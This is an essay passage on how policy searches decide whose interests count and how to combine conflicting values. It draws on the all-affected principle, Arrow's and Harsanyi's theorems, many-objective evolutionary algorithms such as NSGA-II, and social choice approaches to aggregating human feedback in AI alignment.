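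A constraint handles conflicting interests crudely, so the usual alternative is to have someone speak for those who are absent. Older children may not need this, since a pupil of 15 can describe what a term without school was like, and Boston's consultation reached some students. Infants need a guardian, most obviously a parent, but parents' interests sometimes differ from their children's. A parent with fixed working hours may want school to start at 7:15 even if the child loses sleep.

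*Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) summarises a proposal by Arrhenius for "guardian angels", who would vote in the interests of people not yet born. Arrhenius's main finding is a warning that, with such representatives, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare. Few people who ask for a voice for future generations have in mind this view, under which 30 billion people with a welfare of 20 each (600 billion in total) would be a better outcome than 10 billion with a welfare of 50 each (500 billion in total).

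In the same volume, Axel Gosseries discusses giving the votes of elderly citizens less weight than those of the young. He finds the main arguments for this somewhat plausible at first sight but thinks they face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, takes the opposite view, that we can't affect, in the sense that matters, people who live several generations from now, so the principle doesn't require us to include them. A common argument for such conclusions is that a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a century, the people alive are not the people who would have lived without the policy, so none of them can say it made them worse off.

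Even if that is correct, a developer can still make the state of a river in 2150 an objective, on the grounds that a healthy river is better than a dead one for whoever lives there. Lagerspetz similarly thinks that representing the unborn is not a matter of their rights, though it might make decisions morally better. In practice, nobody can check the representative, because people living in 2150 can't vote against someone who misjudged their needs long before, as voters today can with a bad minister.

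People across a border are easier to include because they can speak for themselves. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* notes that a decision taken democratically in one country can feel like oppression or tyranny in another. Boudou's *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle* rejects a worldwide electorate but uses the principle to argue for realistic forms of participation and representation across borders. In a policy search, a neighbouring country's farmers could write their own objective and see how every candidate policy scores on it. They would have no vote on the result, but policymakers could no longer tell the farmers' government that nobody knew how the policy would affect them.

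### Preferences and interests

Children and future people can state their preferences only in part or not at all, so others must estimate their interests. Adults can usually state their preferences, but these can differ from their interests. Some participants in the heart transplant survey may have given distance a low weight because they didn't know the medical risk of long journeys. They preferred to largely ignore distance, but if they ever need a heart, it will be in their interest to receive one that works.

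An agency that counts interests directly has to define them. Arrhenius wants an index of the effects that entitle people to a say, similar to the lists of basic goods philosophers use in discussions of equality. The danger is paternalism, as Lagerspetz notes in discussing how to define harm. If officials can overrule what people say they want by citing those people's true interests, asking them becomes a formality.

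When a preference is ill-informed, supplying the missing fact and asking again is usually better than discarding it. The first answers are still worth hearing. In the lung exercise, participants who objected to measuring survival over one year had noticed something the organisers had missed. A test of knowledge would also exclude some groups more than others, and people who know little about transplants may know a lot about living far from a hospital.

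Hostile preferences are harder, because more information may not change them. Philosophers use the term "nosy preference" for a wish about how other people live their own lives. Arrhenius holds that I should have no power over your reading or your bedroom habits, even if they disgust me so much that my well-being suffers.

Suppose a city evolves plans for reopening after an epidemic and includes public ratings in the fitness score. One plan lets a minority's places of worship open early. The minority's 100 members each rate this plan +5, and the 900 other residents each rate it −1. The sum is −400, so the plan loses. Suppose also that 600 of the 900 object because they dislike the minority, and the other 300 because they fear infection. Without the 600 hostile ratings, the sum is +200 and the plan wins.

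The case for leaving out preferences that come from dislike of a minority is strong. If they were counted, members of the minority would lose something important to them because other people dislike them, and they would lose more as more people disliked them. An evolutionary search would make this worse by breeding from the plans that please the hostile majority most.

But a rule that removes only those ratings is hard to write. A rule that excluded every preference about other people's lives would remove the wish to see more poor patients get hearts. It would also remove most of the heart survey, since few participants probably expected to need a transplant. Excluding only hostile preferences would require judging motives, and a rating of −1 looks the same whether it comes from dislike or fear. If the city asked for reasons, residents would soon learn which reasons count. Whoever ran the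 filter could also use it to dismiss opponents.

The city can avoid much of this by asking residents only about effects on their own lives and about general goals. Its fitness already includes predicted infections, so counting the fear of infection again in the ratings gives it double weight. The city could also protect worship with a constraint that treats similar buildings alike. A resident who dislikes the minority could still vote for stricter rules on all gatherings, but would have to live under them too.

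## How conflicting values are combined

After a town decides whose views count and finds out what those people want, it still needs a rule for turning conflicting wishes into one choice. In an evolutionary search, the town can also use that rule to select the parents of each new generation, so the rule affects which policies the search generates as well as which one is chosen.

### Three groups and three policies

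In a hypothetical town of 100 people, group A has 60 members, group B has 30 and group C has 10. A search has found three policies, and the table shows what each member of a group would gain from each. For now, we assume that one unit of gain means the same to everybody.

| Policy | Each member of A | Each member of B | Each member of C | Total for the town | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
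| P | 6 | 3 | 2 | 470 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 8 | 1 | 550 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 400 | 4 |

No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A majority vote picks P, because the 60 members of A like it best. A rule that maximises the total picks Q, and a rule that favours the worst-off picks R.

Majority voting gives everyone an equal say, and nobody has to measure benefits. But it ignores how much people have at stake. For example, moving from P to Q would take one unit from each member of A and give five to each member of B. The redistribution rule that Koster and colleagues trained on votes has the same weakness.

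Adding up benefits accounts for those stakes but not for who receives the benefits. It leaves C's members with 1 each because B's gains outweigh C's losses.

The worst-off rule protects C by selecting R over Q, which gives C's members 30 more units in total and everyone else 180 fewer. It would still select R if C had only one member.

Other rules fall in between, such as the Atkinson formula from the Zambezi study, in which a higher ε means a stronger dislike of inequality. For each policy, the table shows the benefit per person that would be just as good if everyone received the same amount.

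| ε | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Q leads until ε reaches about 1.9. P then leads narrowly until ε reaches 2, and R leads after that. So each of the three policies is best under some consistent view about inequality.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Now suppose the benefits come from a survey, and the members of A tend to write large numbers. The policies affect everyone exactly as before, but A's scores are three times as high, at 18 for P, 15 for Q and 12 for R. The totals become 1,190 for P, 1,150 for Q and 880 for R, so P overtakes Q. Any exaggeration by a factor above 2.33 would put P ahead of Q.

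A common remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Exaggeration then has no effect. But P still beats Q, by 63 to 60, because rescaling treats A's range of 2 units as equal to B's range of 5. The result also depends on which bad options are in the list. If the search adds a hopeless policy that gives A nothing, B 3 and C 1, A's range widens, the gap between P and Q in A's rescaled scores shrinks, and Q wins by 80 to 63. Evolution constantly produces hopeless policies, so developers who rescale should fix the two ends of each scale before the search starts.

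The rules require different kinds of comparison. Adding 5 to every score from C raises all three totals by 50 and leaves their order unchanged, so ranking by total requires only a common unit. The same change switches the worst-off rule's choice from R to Q, because C no longer looks badly off, so that rule requires comparing who is worse off than whom. Majority voting requires neither a common unit nor that comparison.

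Physical quantities such as days in hospital partly avoid this problem, since people can't inflate them by giving a higher rating. But a day in hospital can still cost a street vendor more than an office worker on sick pay.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting avoids comparisons between people, but it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose group A ranks three policies in the order P, Q, R, group B ranks them Q, R, P, and group C ranks them R, P, Q. If A had only 35 members, with 30 in B and 10 in C, P would beat Q by 45 votes to 30, Q would beat R by 65 to 10, and R would beat P by 40 to 35. A search that always kept the majority's choice between two candidates could replace P with R, R with Q and Q with P, and repeat this cycle forever. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

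The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his five conditions:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
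4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the society's.
5. The rule's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule based on people's rankings meets all five conditions.

Majority voting violates the second condition. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking, violates the fifth. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, P gets 230 points, Q gets 220 and R gets 150. Suppose the search then adds Q′, a copy of Q that is very slightly worse for everybody. With four points now given for first place, Q gets 320 and P gets 300. Nobody has changed their mind about P and Q, but Q now wins because everyone ranks it above Q′. This matters little in an election, but mutation constantly makes near-copies in an evolutionary search,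 so a policy's score could depend on how many slightly worse versions of it exist.

There are at least three ways to avoid the theorem's result, each relevant to policy search, so the theorem does not show that every way of combining values is unfair or arbitrary.

One is to have options that lie along a line. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting gives a proper ranking if the number of voters is odd and each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The median voter's favourite comes first. The Covid-19 slider, which ran from strict policies to lax ones, could fit. With three or more objectives, the front is usually a surface, so Black's result no longer applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the pattern Black's result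 requires, which is an argument for the panels chosen by lot.

Another solution is to have people grade each option, using words such as "good" or "terrible", and compare the median grades. This meets versions of all five conditions, but people have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. It also wouldn't help B or C, because the median member of this town always belongs to A.

The third is to use the strength of people's preferences. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring strength is not enough, because the rule must also compare it between people. The total and worst-off rules both rely on such comparisons, so Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude Q or R. But the theorem does show that a survey that collects only rankings, as the Consensus Game did, leaves out information that a good rule may need.

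### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that anyone who accepts a few mild conditions has to add up people's utilities. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves lists three conditions. Each person's ranking of risky prospects must obey expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The overall ranking, which orders prospects by how good they are for society, must obey it too. Finally, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it must be better overall. Together, these conditions imply that the overall ranking can be written as a sum of individual utilities.

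These utilities come from comparing policies with gambles. A person's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. If a policy is as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, its utility for her is 0.7.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from, using two people and some fruit. The same reasoning works for clinics. Suppose a government could build a clinic in Ann's village, in Bob's, in both or in neither, and each of them cares only about their own village. Compare two ways of tossing a coin:

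- Heads builds both clinics, and tails builds neither.
- Heads builds only Ann's clinic, and tails builds only Bob's.

Ann and Bob each have a 50 per cent chance of a clinic under either toss, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them and, by Harsanyi's last condition, equally good overall. If building neither clinic counts as 0, the first toss is worth half the value of building both, and the second is worth half the value of building Ann's plus half the value of building Bob's. The value of building both must then be the sum of the values of building each one alone.

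People who care about equality for its own sake can object to this step. They may think the first toss is better because it always treats the villages alike, while the second always leaves one village without a clinic, even though each person's chances are the same in both.

In the best-known objection, Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but argued that his utilities describe how people rank gambles, which needn't match how well off they are. Suppose the benefits in the town's table measure well-being, and everyone is so cautious that they would take a certain 5.1 over an even chance of 4 or 8. With utilities that fit this caution, Harsanyi's sum ranks the policies as in the ε = 3 row, with R first, whereas adding up well-being itself puts Q first. The theorem doesn't require the utilities it adds to measure well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations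 of Utilitarianism*, describes the criticism as a claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusions need cardinal utility, in which the sizes of differences matter.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" had no single precise numerical meaning, so he had no separate quantity to confuse with utility. On her view, the dispute is mainly about words. She may be right, but a developer still has to decide whether to ask people about gambles or to estimate something like years of healthy life, and the two methods can lead to different policies.

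A more serious limitation for a policy search is that the theorem doesn't provide the weights. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, and the theorem shows only that some set of scales makes the sum correct. The town can't use it to find out whether A's scores are three times too high. When Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the answers to their heart transplant survey, they had to settle this by choosing a scale for each participant's weights.

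### Keeping the groups apart

Every rule for combining groups' values is open to dispute, so developers might prefer not to combine them during the search. Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka (2016) argue for this in water planning in *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*. Planners traditionally merge several performance measures into one objective, either by weighting them or by grouping similar ones. According to the paper, Arrow's theorem implies that some concerns will then dictate the result, unintentionally and unpredictably. In a case study of urban water supply in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas, versions of the problem with fewer, merged objectives gave biased advice about risk. The researchers recommend keeping objectives separate and using an evolutionary program that shows the trade-offs.

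The recommendation is sensible, but Arrow's theorem gives it less support than the title suggests. The theorem can apply to criteria instead of people, but it covers only rules that use rankings, and a weighted sum of costs and shortages uses the numbers themselves. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised another doubt about applying it to moral criteria. A voter could rank the options in any order, but a criterion ranks a given set of options in only one way, so the rule doesn't have to handle every possible ranking. The same seems true when the criterion is a reservoir's cost.

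Tripling group A's scores made A's favourite win, even though nobody had decided to give A more influence. Keeping each group's scores as a separate objective prevents this, because multiplying one group's scores by three doesn't change which policies dominate which others.

Dominance avoids Arrow's theorem by not producing a complete ranking, so it does not rank P, Q and R against each other. In effect, every group has a veto, because one policy can displace another only if no group loses by it. This protects C, and it would protect the herders if their lost pasture were an objective. But the veto is the same whatever a group's size, so C's ten members have as much power to keep a policy on the front as A's sixty.

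### Why ten objectives leave little to select on

The vetoes become a problem as the number of groups grows. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate how often dominance can separate two candidates. Suppose there are m objectives, the scores on them are independent, and there are no ties. The first candidate has a one-half chance of being better on any given objective, so its chance of being better on all of them is 1/2ᵐ. The second candidate has the same chance. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore

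2 × 1/2ᵐ = 2^(1−m)

The last column of the table applies their formula for a batch of comparisons to 100 random pairs.

| Objectives | Chance that one candidate dominates the other | Chance that 100 comparisons produce no winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 25% | almost 0 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 99.98% |

Allmendinger and colleagues also measured what share of all possible candidates is on the front in artificial test problems. The share was under 5 per cent with two objectives and about half with seven. With 20 it was over 99 per cent, so being on the front hardly distinguished one candidate from another.

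Real objectives are seldom independent. Dominance is more common than the formula predicts when groups' scores rise together, as when all groups benefit from fewer infections, and rarer when the groups compete. In the extreme case of a fixed amount of water, every litre one group gains is lost by another, so no division dominates any other, even with only two groups. Separate objectives therefore give the search the least guidance when groups conflict most.

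When neither of two candidates dominates the other, NSGA-II, the procedure behind the Covid-19 policies, breaks the tie by favouring the one in a less crowded part of the front. To measure crowding, it sorts the candidates by score on each objective, finds the gap between a candidate's two neighbours, and adds up the gaps. This works well with two objectives, because neighbours on one are also neighbours on the other, but with three it can go badly wrong, as these seven invented plans show.

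| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 49 | 80 | 21 |
| 3 | 51 | 20 | 79 |
| 4 | 80 | 49 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 51 | 79 |
| 6 | 80 | 21 | 49 |
| 7 | 20 | 79 | 51 |

Each plan divides 150 units among the groups, so none dominates another. Plan 1 is the only one that gives every group an equal share, and every other plan differs from it by about 30 units for two of the groups. But on each objective, its two neighbours score 49 and 51, so NSGA-II rates it as the most crowded plan and drops it if one has to go.

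Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, studied a simple test problem in which every candidate is on the Pareto front. They proved that with three or more objectives, the time NSGA-II needs to find the whole front grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if the population is large. They attribute this to the crowding measure, which treats each objective separately.

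A successor, NSGA-III, replaces the crowding measure with reference points that developers set in advance, as *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (2025) explains. Each point stands for a balance between the objectives, and the program looks for good candidates near each one. An evenly spaced grid of points seems neutral, but its size grows quickly with the number of objectives. For ten groups, the smallest such grid with a point that gives weight to every group has 92,378 points. Developers can pick fewer points by hand, but then they are choosing which compromises the search will explore. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) notes that mathematical guarantees for many objectives have appeared only in the last few years, and only for simple test functions.

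Other programs split the problem into many small searches, each for a different weighted sum of the objectives. This gives every search a clear direction, but weighted sums can miss compromises. Suppose three plans give two groups (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, the equal plan always scores 4 and at least one of the lopsided plans scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects the equal plan. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend other formulas for such cases. The worst-off rule would select the equal plan here.

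Studies differ on how well programs search when there are many objectives. Kasprzyk and colleagues report that adding objectives could make the search more effective and reliable with Borg, a program that adapts its own search methods as it runs. But Giuliani and Castelletti found six objectives on the Susquehanna very challenging for modern programs. Both studies are about water, so the number of objectives can't be the only factor. How the objectives relate to each other and which program is used probably matter too, and an agency would have to test its own problem.

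Even with a perfect search, a group's average could still hide large losses for some of its members, as the land-use averages did. Giving each of the 100 residents a separate objective would avoid this, but one candidate would then almost never dominate another. The results would also still depend on the formula chosen within each objective. On the Red River, that choice shifted a whole front towards electricity.

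Somebody has to choose a policy from the front. If that person picks Q, the town gets the policy that the total rule would have selected, whether or not anyone stated the rule. The advantage of separate objectives is that they postpone the choice until people can see the options.

### Voting rules for computed policies

Researchers who train artificial intelligence systems on human judgements face the same problem and have begun to use social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's work. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argued that the theory should help decide which people give feedback, what kind they give, and how developers combine it. These questions are close to Baum's questions of standing, measurement and aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues called for research and said that little work had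 yet connected the two fields.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the work since then, shows that developers may be using a voting rule without having chosen one. To train a language model, they commonly ask many people which of two answers is better and fit a single score to all the replies. According to the survey, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, as the voting rule called the Borda count does. The survey also covers proofs that such methods violate desirable properties under certain conditions.

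The finding matters for policy search because PASTEL fits its preference model with the same kind of formula. PASTEL serves one user, but an agency could pool answers from the whole town. If all 100 residents compared every pair of policies, P would win 130 comparisons, Q 120 and R 50, which is the Borda order. Adding the inferior copy Q′ would again put Q ahead. An agency that pools answers should therefore control which policies residents compare, because near-copies from the search will otherwise influence the result.

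*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) looks for a single policy, acting over many steps, to serve people who want different things from it. There are infinitely many possible policies, too many to list for a vote, so the researchers describe each one by how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, these descriptions form a many-sided solid. A policy is in a person's top tenth if it is better for them than the policies that make up 90 per cent of the solid's volume.

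They show that several voting rules carry over to this setting and are practical to compute. One is the Borda count, which compares a policy with every possible policy, so a few extra copies of Q in the population make no difference. Another is quantile fairness, which looks for a policy that ranks high enough in everyone's ordering. A third, the proportional veto core, lets each group block a share of the possible policies in proportion to its size. C could then block roughly the tenth of the policies that it likes least. This veto is weaker than the one C has when every group is an objective, but it reflects C's small size.

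None of these rules requires comparing how strongly different people feel. If A triples its scores, A's ordering of the policies doesn't change, so neither does the result. The drawback is that B's large gain from Q counts only through B's ranking. The volumes also depend on how developers describe the problem. If they list one action twice under slightly different names, the solid changes shape, and a policy could drop out of someone's top tenth.
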